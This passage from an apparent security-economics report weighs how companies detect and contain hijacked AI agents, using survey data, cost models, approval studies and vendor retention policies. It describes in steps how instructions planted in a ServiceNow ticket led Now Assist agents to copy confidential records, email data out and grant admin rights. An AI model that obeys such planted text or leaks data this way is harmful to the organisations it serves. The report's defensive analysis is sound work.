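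*Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches* (Bana et al., 2022) cites earlier research showing that preventive investment is cheaper and more effective, but that most companies invest after an incident or invest too little. Canary tokens could help by revealing a small theft before a large one occurs.

### Agent security budgets in 2026

Surveys from 2026 show that many companies have already noticed problems with their agents, but estimates of how many vary widely. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports on a survey by the security company Trellix. OODA Loop's *Most enterprises can't stop stage-three AI agent threats, VentureBeat survey finds* includes figures from Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents. Cognizant's *Cybersecurity's new AI baseline* (2026) and a study by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body,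 give two more estimates.

| Survey | Who paid | Respondents | Share reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trellix | Trellix, a security vendor | 600 chief information security officers (CISOs) | 95% linked an agent or other autonomous system to an insider incident in 12 months |
| Gravitee | Gravitee, an agent software vendor | 919 executives and practitioners | 88% had an agent security incident in 12 months |
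| Cognizant | Cognizant, an IT services company | 201 American security leaders | 83% had an AI-related incident in 24 months |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Zenity, an agent security vendor | Organisations using AI agents | 47% had an agent incident in a year |

Much of the spread probably comes from differing definitions. Trellix counted any link between an agent and an insider incident, however minor. The invented company could not use any of these figures to estimate how often thieves succeed, since an incident might be an agent deleting the wrong file. The surveys also leave out silent compromises. Every sponsor in the table sells products or services that a worried customer might buy.

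Cognizant's results suggest that the number of incidents companies report depends heavily on how well they detect them. Companies whose security was led by a CISO were more likely than average to report incidents (93%), which Cognizant attributes mainly to better detection. In the same poll, 93% said they had experienced prompt injection, but only 38% called it a top concern. Cognizant does not explain how 93% could have experienced prompt injection when only 83% had any AI-related incident, so those two figures may refer to different groups. If the gap between experience and concern is real, most security leaders have noticed prompt injections without ranking them as a top concern.

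Spending figures conflict as well. Cognizant found that 97% of companies had raised their security budgets in the past year, 43% of them by more than 15%. But *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026) reports an average increase of only 5%, up from 4% a year earlier, in a survey by the research firm IANS and the recruitment firm Artico Search. Cognizant's figures would almost certainly put the average above 6%, so the two surveys must have reached different kinds of company or measured different things. The IANS figure seems a better guide to the overall trend, because IANS publishes these surveys every year and has less to gain from a high number.

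About seven in ten CISOs in the IANS survey named AI as their top priority for new spending, although that includes using AI to automate security work. Help Net Security's *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list* (2026) describes a PwC survey in which half of security and technology executives ranked attacks on AI systems among the five threats they were least prepared for. PwC, which sells security advice, also found that 84% of security and finance leaders expected their budgets to grow.

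Companies spend only about 6% of their security budgets on agent risk, according to a February 2026 survey of 300 business leaders by Arkose Labs, which sells fraud prevention. Yet 97% of respondents expected a serious agent incident within a year. According to Jones, security budgets are about $1 million at companies with revenue up to $100 million and more than $30 million at the largest companies. Combining the two surveys gives roughly $60,000 to $1.8 million a year for agent risk. A company that spends 6% on agent risk would need a total security budget of $4 million to afford the $240,000 product in the worked example.

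McKinsey's *AI agents raise cybersecurity stakes* projects that spending on agent security will more than triple, to about 15% of security budgets, by 2029, with much of the money coming from elsewhere in those budgets. In a March 2026 survey of 302 CISOs by the consultancy BCG and the research network GLG, respondents expected AI to push up security spending for one or two years before growth returned to normal.

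None of this shows that detecting a compromise changes what a company buys. There seems to be no public account of a named company buying, upgrading or cancelling a protection product because its alarms had caught a hijacked agent. Cognizant found that 82% of companies had paused an AI deployment over security concerns, but those concerns may not have come from incidents. OpenRouter did change its purchasing by removing suppliers, but it did so after leaks at suppliers, not after an injection.

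Examples may be lacking partly because few companies could prove that an agent was responsible for a loss. In the Arkose Labs survey, only 26% were very confident that they could show an agent had caused an incident. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that 46% of organisations could not easily produce a complete record of one agent's activity over the past 30 days. A security manager who can't show that an agent caused a loss will have trouble using that loss to justify a budget for agent protection.

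### When containment is the better purchase

A company may be able to reduce its risk more cheaply without learning how often thieves succeed. Jaushin Lee, chief executive of Zentera Systems, argues in Help Net Security's *AI supply chain risk is showing up in developer workflows first* that a company with money for one project should choose segmentation over monitoring its AI tools. Segmentation divides a network so that each machine can reach only the systems it needs, which Lee says limits the damage from unforeseen attacks. Zentera sells segmentation, and he gives no figures, but his reasoning is sound. The SANS and AWS guidance similarly ranks denying unapproved tool calls above monitoring.

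Suppose segmentation reduces the cost of each compromise at the invented company from $400,000 to $100,000. With one compromise a year, segmentation saves $300,000 a year. Suppose monitoring catches half of compromises and a fast response halves the loss from each of those. Monitoring would then save 0.5 × 0.5 × $400,000 = $100,000 a year. On these assumptions, segmentation is worth three times as much as monitoring.

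The result depends on which data the thief takes. The hypothetical company's agent needs both supplier records and email to do its job, so segmentation that keeps it out of the payroll system won't stop it from emailing a supplier's bank details to a stranger. If most of the potential loss comes from supplier records, segmentation might only reduce the cost of a compromise to $350,000, and monitoring would be the better purchase.

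Access rules have the same limit. The SANS and AWS guidance also recommends restricting each search to records the agent's user may see, and filtering the results before they reach the model. This would stop an agent from giving an employee someone else's files, but it would not have stopped EchoLeak, in which Copilot read documents the employee was allowed to open.

Lee acknowledges that segmentation takes time because several departments have to agree on it, and that auditors may pressure a company into installing AI monitoring first. A few canary tokens are cheap enough to plant in the meantime. The main budget choice is between segmentation and more expensive monitoring, such as an anomaly detector that needs two people to read its alarms.

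### Reasons not to look

Some companies may prefer not to know whether their data has been stolen. California's 2002 law applied to a company that "discovered" unauthorised access to personal data, so a company that never looked had nothing to announce. Suppose that finding a theft early saves the invented company $150,000 of a $400,000 loss, but that telling customers, hiring lawyers and losing business costs it $250,000. The company is $100,000 worse off for having looked, even if its customers benefit greatly from the warning.

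This holds only if the theft would otherwise stay secret. If it comes out later, the company still pays the $250,000 and has missed the chance to limit the damage. In this example, looking is cheaper if the chance of later exposure is above 40%. Outsiders sometimes find out first. Dragos told three hosting companies about their breaches, and SecureWorld reports that about 4% of organisations first heard of an agent problem from a customer or partner. A court may treat a late disclosure more harshly. California's law allowed customers to sue companies that failed to report a breach.

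Surveys provide only indirect evidence that companies avoid looking for bad news. In the Trellix survey, the most common barrier to detecting insider incidents was privacy, legal and compliance limits on monitoring, cited by 46%. Many of those limits protect employees, so a company that obeys them is not necessarily avoiding bad news. In the same survey, 69% of CISOs worried about personal liability. That worry could lead a CISO to keep thorough records as a defence, or to avoid creating records that a lawyer could later use.

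A company also has less reason to look when somebody else bears the loss. Anderson's example is fraud at cash machines. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

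The invented company's suppliers are in a similar position to those customers. If a thief uses stolen bank details against a supplier, part of the loss falls on the supplier. If suppliers bear half of the $400,000, the product prevents $240,000 of losses in total but saves the company only $120,000, so the company would refuse to pay $200,000 for it even with perfect alarms. Contracts or laws that make the company pay for its suppliers' losses would remove this gap, which better detection alone would not do.

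### When the vendor calls the behaviour intended

Evidence of a weakness may also fail to persuade the vendor, who is often best placed to fix it. In November 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni published an attack on Now Assist, a set of AI agents in ServiceNow's software for handling support requests. Agents on the same team could find each other and hand off tasks they could not do alone. *ServiceNow AI agents can be tricked* (The Hacker News, 2025) quotes Costello calling the discovery alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI".

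Costello created a user who could open support tickets but not read other people's. As that user, he opened a ticket and wrote instructions in its description for any agent reading it to copy the text of another ticket into this one, and to ask other agents for help if necessary. An administrator then asked a harmless agent, whose job was to categorise tickets, to process it. That agent recruited another that could read and change records. Both ran with the administrator's permissions, so the second agent could read the confidential ticket, and it copied the text into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to email data out and to give an attacker's account administrator rights.

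ServiceNow told Costello that the system was working as designed. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* reports that the company updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risk, but left the feature on by default. Costello thinks customers should have to turn it on themselves. ServiceNow quickly fixed another flaw that AppOmni found, BodySnatcher, which let an attacker impersonate a user by knowing only their email address. The different responses are understandable, since cooperation between agents is part of what customers pay for and nobody wants impersonation.

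Whether a vendor treats a behaviour as a vulnerability affects what buyers learn about it. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a public vulnerability number and fixed it for everyone. When a vendor calls a behaviour intended, there may be neither, so each customer has to read the documentation and change its own settings. Costello recommends putting powerful agents on separate teams and requiring a person to supervise any tool that changes records or sends email. AppOmni sells a product that monitors these agents, so it benefits if customers take the risk seriously, but customers can change the settings without buying the product.

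A customer could test its own system with a decoy ticket containing a canary string. In the main attack, the attacker reads the stolen text by opening their own ticket, so the text never leaves ServiceNow. A scanner that checks only email and web requests would miss it, so the customer would also need to scan everything that agents write into tickets. If the string turned up in an outsider's ticket, the customer could use that evidence to decide whether to change the settings, ask ServiceNow for a different default or look for another supplier.

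## Deciding how much friction to accept

A control can be cheap to buy and still expensive to use. Costello's advice to have a person supervise any tool that sends email needs no new software, but it takes up someone's time with every message. Friction is the delay, blocked work, approval requests or loss of privacy that a control imposes on users. At the invented company it could take five forms:

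| Friction | Example | Who bears it | What the logs can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval requests | Someone confirms each email before it goes out | The staff who approve | How many requests they refuse, and how fast they answer |
| Blocked destinations | The agent can write only to addresses in the supplier records | New suppliers, and the staff who deal with them | How many harmless messages the rule stops |
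| Disabled features | The agent cannot open web pages | Users whose tasks need the web | How many tasks use the feature |
| Delay | An email waits until a reviewer is free | Whoever is waiting for the reply | The time between writing and sending |
| Retention of content | The model supplier stores every prompt for 30 days | Everyone whose data is in the prompts | Little, because retention is what makes some logs possible |

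Most delay comes from waiting for human reviewers. The slowest defence in Chauhan and Revankar's tests added about a tenth of a second, but waiting for a reviewer to return from lunch can add an hour.

Telemetry can justify friction by recording real attempts to steal data. If the log contains three attempts this month to email bank details to unknown domains, staff have a reason to put up with an approval step. Telemetry can also replace friction, because a company that records every action and can stop a session quickly can let low-risk actions run unattended. An action should count as low-risk only if staff could undo or contain the harm afterwards. Looking up a supplier qualifies, but sending an email does not, because staff cannot recall it once a thief has received it. Most of the company's tool calls send nothing outside, so the difficult decisions concern the 5,000 outward actions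 a day.

### How people handle approval requests

The best public evidence on approvals comes from Claude Code, which traditionally asked permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But when Claude presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. Some of these rejections may be about design rather than safety, but they suggest that people look closely at some requests.

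Anthropic also tested approvals directly, hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. One approval request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

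Anthropic gave the same commands to a classifier, which blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped six that the classifier missed, so using both would have caught 943 (89.6%), and the human check added almost nothing. The testers had no project of their own to protect, so developers might be more careful in real work.

Many users bypass approval requests entirely. By June 2026, about 48% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets practically any command run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. A company that requires too many approvals may therefore be less protected than one that requires a few.

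Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, uses the classifier to check each tool call and block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The classifier is meant never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

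Anthropic compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, separately tested the classifier with artificial examples built to expose its weaknesses. After Anthropic improved the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

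Another outside company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt injection attempts against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But even with permission checks off, the average success rate was only 0.09%, so the result is mostly due to the models themselves.

Auto mode still causes some friction. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May have had at least one blocked action. At the same rate, the invented company would see blocked actions in 2,000 sessions a day, although Claude often finds a safer way to continue without asking anyone.

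A sandbox can also reduce the number of permission requests. It restricts the files and network addresses a program can reach, so actions inside those limits need no approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced sandboxing in Claude Code and reported that it cut permission requests by 84% in internal use. This figure does not show how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped.

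Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that sandboxes take work to maintain because someone has to configure each new capability. They also have the same limit as segmentation. Anthropic warns that any sandbox with network access can still leak whatever the agent can read.

### What an approval costs

Suppose a person at the invented company approves every outward action. Each approval takes 20 seconds, and an hour of staff time costs $60. The yearly cost is

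5,000 × 20 seconds × 250 days = 6,944 hours, or about $417,000

Approving every outward action would occupy three or four people full time. If 4% of outward actions go to a destination the agent has never contacted, limiting approval to those leaves 200 requests a day and costs about $16,700 a year. The narrower alarm rule from earlier, which also requires private data and an outsider's text in the session, leaves about 50 requests a day and costs about $4,200 a year.

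A policy pays for itself if it prevents a share of losses at least equal to its cost divided by the expected yearly loss. The table uses the earlier figure of $400,000 per compromise.

| Compromises a year | Expected yearly loss | Approve everything | Approve first-time destinations | Approve with the narrower rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (one in ten years) | $40,000 | More than 100% | 42% | 10% |
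| 1 | $400,000 | 104% | 4.2% | 1.0% |
| 10 | $4 million | 10% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

With one compromise a year, requiring reviewers to approve every action would lose money even if they stopped every theft. If they stopped only 13.6% of thefts, as Anthropic's testers did, the policy would break even at about eight compromises a year.

Requiring approval for first-time destinations is much more likely to be worth the cost, but that depends on how tired the reviewers are. Suppose 80% of thefts go to a new destination. With one compromise a year, reviewers would have to stop 5.2% of the thefts they see for the policy to cover its cost. Anthropic's testers stopped 17% at the start of a session, but slightly less than 5.2% after 50 requests. One person handling all 200 requests might therefore prevent less in losses than the work costs. Ten people handling 20 each would spend the same total time and,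 at the 17% rate, prevent about $54,000 of losses a year.

Judging an unfamiliar email address is a different task from judging a computer command, so the company should test how often its own reviewers stop bad requests. It can add staged requests to their queue, each asking to send a fake supplier's details to a test inbox. If reviewers stop 14 out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for their true stop rate is about 9% to 22%, all of it above the 5.2% they need.

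Telemetry also supplies several of the other figures. The dispatcher's log gives the number of outward actions, the share that go to new destinations and the time each approval takes. Dividing confirmed alarms by the detection rate gives a rough estimate of the number of compromises. The hourly cost comes from payroll, and the loss per compromise comes from the finance and legal departments. The 80% is the hardest to establish, because the company would have to investigate several real thefts to learn where attackers send data.

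### Moving a rule from recording to blocking

Web application firewalls (which screen requests to websites) and data-loss prevention software (which screens outgoing files and messages) commonly have a recording mode like Sophos's silent rules. A new rule can start in that mode, move to a warning the user can override, and finally block the action until security staff release it.

The company can use the costs above to set a threshold for each move. It doesn't know how often compromises happen, so it could assume only one every ten years, which gives an expected loss of $40,000 a year. If a rule that matches 80% of thefts is worth enforcing on that assumption, it is also worth enforcing if thefts are more common.

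If users heed a warning 13.6% of the time, warning them about matches instead of only recording them would save 0.8 × 0.136 × $40,000, or about $4,350 a year. Each harmless match per day costs $83 a year in 20-second interruptions, so warnings save more than they cost up to about 52 harmless matches a day.

Blocking stops every theft that matches, so it saves about $27,600 a year more than a warning. But releasing a harmless message that was blocked might take 15 minutes of staff time, which costs $15. At that rate, each harmless match per day costs $3,750 a year, about $3,670 more than with a warning. Blocking is therefore better when there are no more than about seven harmless matches a day.

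| Stage | What the user notices | Conditions for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Nothing | 20 working days of data, all 60 staged leaks caught, and at most 50 harmless matches a day |
| Warning | A request to confirm the message | 20 more working days, all 60 staged leaks caught again, and at most 7 harmless matches a day |
| Blocking | The message does not go out until security staff release it | Return to warning if harmless blocks stay above 7 a day for two weeks |

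To cut matches from 50 a day to seven, staff can use the recorded matches to add approved suppliers' domains to the allowlist and exempt routine jobs. Each exemption gives an attacker another possible route, so staff should try sending some of the staged leaks through the exemptions.

Evidence of more frequent attacks justifies more friction. If confirmed alarms persuade the company that it suffers one compromise a year instead of one every ten years, both thresholds rise tenfold, and it should accept about 75 harmless blocks a day. A check for a canary token in outgoing text can skip the early stages because it finds a match only two or three times a year.

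The main risk of starting a rule in record-only mode is that it never leaves that mode. People complain the same day when a rule blocks their email, but nobody complains about a theft that a record-only rule failed to stop. Staff may also decide to wait until the rule catches a real attack. With one compromise a year, a rule that matches 80% of thefts has only about a 6% chance of recording one in 20 working days. The conditions in the table therefore depend on harmless matches and staged leaks, which the company can count without waiting for a real attack.

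Each rule also needs an owner and a decision date. If the rule has met its conditions by then, it moves up automatically unless the owner gives a written reason to delay. If it hasn't, the owner either narrows it and tries again, or keeps it only as a record for investigators and stops calling it a future control.

Anthropic rolled out auto mode in stages with published dates, although this change removed approval requests instead of adding them. Auto mode was optional at first, then became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14, 2026. Anthropic planned to do the same for Enterprise customers within about a month, after their administrators had reviewed the change, but it still hadn't done so as of an October 22 update.

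### Turning features off

A company can avoid both approvals and alarms by removing the features an attacker would use. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits or turns off live web access, images in answers, Deep Research, Agent Mode, live connections to other services and file downloads. ChatGPT can still browse, but only through stored copies of pages, so no request reaches an outside server.

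These restrictions would block the routes used in several of the attacks described earlier. ShadowLeak needed Deep Research to open the attacker's web address, and EchoLeak needed an image in the answer. The restrictions work even if the model follows the attacker's instructions completely, and no classifier can guarantee that protection. But users lose much of what makes an agent useful. Administrators can reduce this loss by choosing which apps, and which actions within them, remain available.

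OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode in February 2026 for its enterprise, education and healthcare plans. It intended the setting for a small group, such as executives and security teams, and said most users did not need it. In June it began offering the setting to personal accounts and smaller businesses. OpenAI had already said in February that a consumer version would follow, so the expansion was not necessarily a response to demand. There seem to be no public figures on how many people have turned Lockdown Mode on, so it is not yet clear how many would give up these features for safety.

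OpenAI also attaches an "Elevated Risk" label to some features that connect to the network, such as internet access in Codex. The label explains the risk and leaves the choice to the user. OpenAI plans to remove the label from a feature once the safeguards are good enough for general use, so this friction is meant to be temporary.

The hypothetical company can check its logs before it disables anything. If only 2% of its sessions open a web page, turning off web access would affect 400 sessions a day. The company could send those sessions to a separate agent that has web access but cannot read supplier records. The main agent would then have one fewer way to send data out, and most users would notice no difference.

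### Retention as the price of visibility

Visibility adds friction of its own because someone has to retain data to examine it later. The 2026 dispute over retention concerned model suppliers, which wanted to detect misuse of their most powerful models.

Some attacks are visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. Each looks much like an ordinary failed request. From June 9, 2026, Anthropic therefore required all inputs and outputs of its Mythos-class models to be stored for 30 days, including those of customers who had previously had zero data retention. Anthropic's reviewers could read a conversation if its systems flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing, and every access was logged.

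In a risk report quoted by Business Today, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and could harm its business, especially if competitors did not follow.

On June 10, PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* relayed a report that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the data retention terms. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026) adds that Anthropic could keep content that broke its usage policies for up to two years.

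OpenAI says it also keeps logs for up to 30 days by default to look for abuse, but approved customers can have zero data retention. On August 19, OpenAI announced in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that those customers would keep that option for the most advanced models. A new system, Private Safety Processing, would look for patterns across related requests. The content stays on the customer's systems, or on OpenAI's, where only the customer's keys can decrypt it. Automated software examines the content and sends OpenAI only the category and severity of any problem.

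Two weeks later, Anthropic announced a similar arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) says that more than 100 customers helped shape it. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the work took hundreds of hours. A public beta opened on November 23.

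The 30-day rule remains, but customers can now store the data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Metz explains in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic's software, run by the cloud provider, occasionally scans the stored data for 15 minutes at a time. If the software finds something suspicious, it alerts both the customer and Anthropic, but Anthropic cannot see the data that triggered the alert. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the customer pays for the storage.

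| | Anthropic's June policy | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | With Anthropic, or in the cloud provider's environment for some customers | The customer's cloud account | The customer's systems, or OpenAI's under the customer's keys |
| Who at the supplier can read it | A few approved reviewers, if it is flagged or the customer asks | Nobody | Nobody |
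| What the supplier learns from an alert | The flagged content | That there is a possible problem | The category and severity |
| Who investigates | Anthropic | The customer | The customer |

Customers seem to have objected mainly to who held and read their data, since the final design still stores it for 30 days. Anthropic found that businesses already monitored their own staff and wanted help doing the same for agents. But businesses have to notify customers and change contracts whenever another company will hold sensitive data, and in regulated industries only certain people may read certain records. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes Munish Kumar Sharma, Wells Fargo's chief information security officer, as saying the system was "exactly what we asked for". His statement comes from Anthropic's announcement, which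 was unlikely to include an unhappy customer. Neither company has announced how many customers use its system.

Both systems scan for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks, and Anthropic's also scans for signs of stolen credentials. Either might detect a hijacked agent. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that Anthropic's system can flag agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by breaking into an internal database. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that continues after being told to stop. A single email containing one supplier's bank details is a much weaker signal, and neither announcement gives a detection rate for anything like it.

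The alerts are also of limited use to an investigator. Anthropic's alerts contain no prompts or responses, and Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the customer's own staff cannot directly read the sealed records in their cloud account. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia says OpenAI's system is no substitute for a company's own forensic records. He argues that zero data retention shifts investigation to the customer.

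Customers who refuse retention can also lose some of their own visibility. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the Compliance API does not capture sessions on users' machines when zero data retention applies to those sessions. If one of them leaked data, the company would have no transcript from Anthropic. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards does not cover uploaded files, and customers who use it cannot submit new batches of requests for later processing.

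By early December 2026, Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models up to version 5.2 still required either ordinary 30-day retention or the customer-held version. OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing in September. On November 25 it announced a closed test of its own private inference in protected hardware with a small group of companies, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026).

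The hypothetical company needs its own log under any of these arrangements, and its suppliers could object to it as customers objected to Anthropic's. If the company encrypted the logged arguments and deleted them after 30 days, as suggested earlier, it would offer suppliers roughly the terms that the banks accepted from Anthropic.
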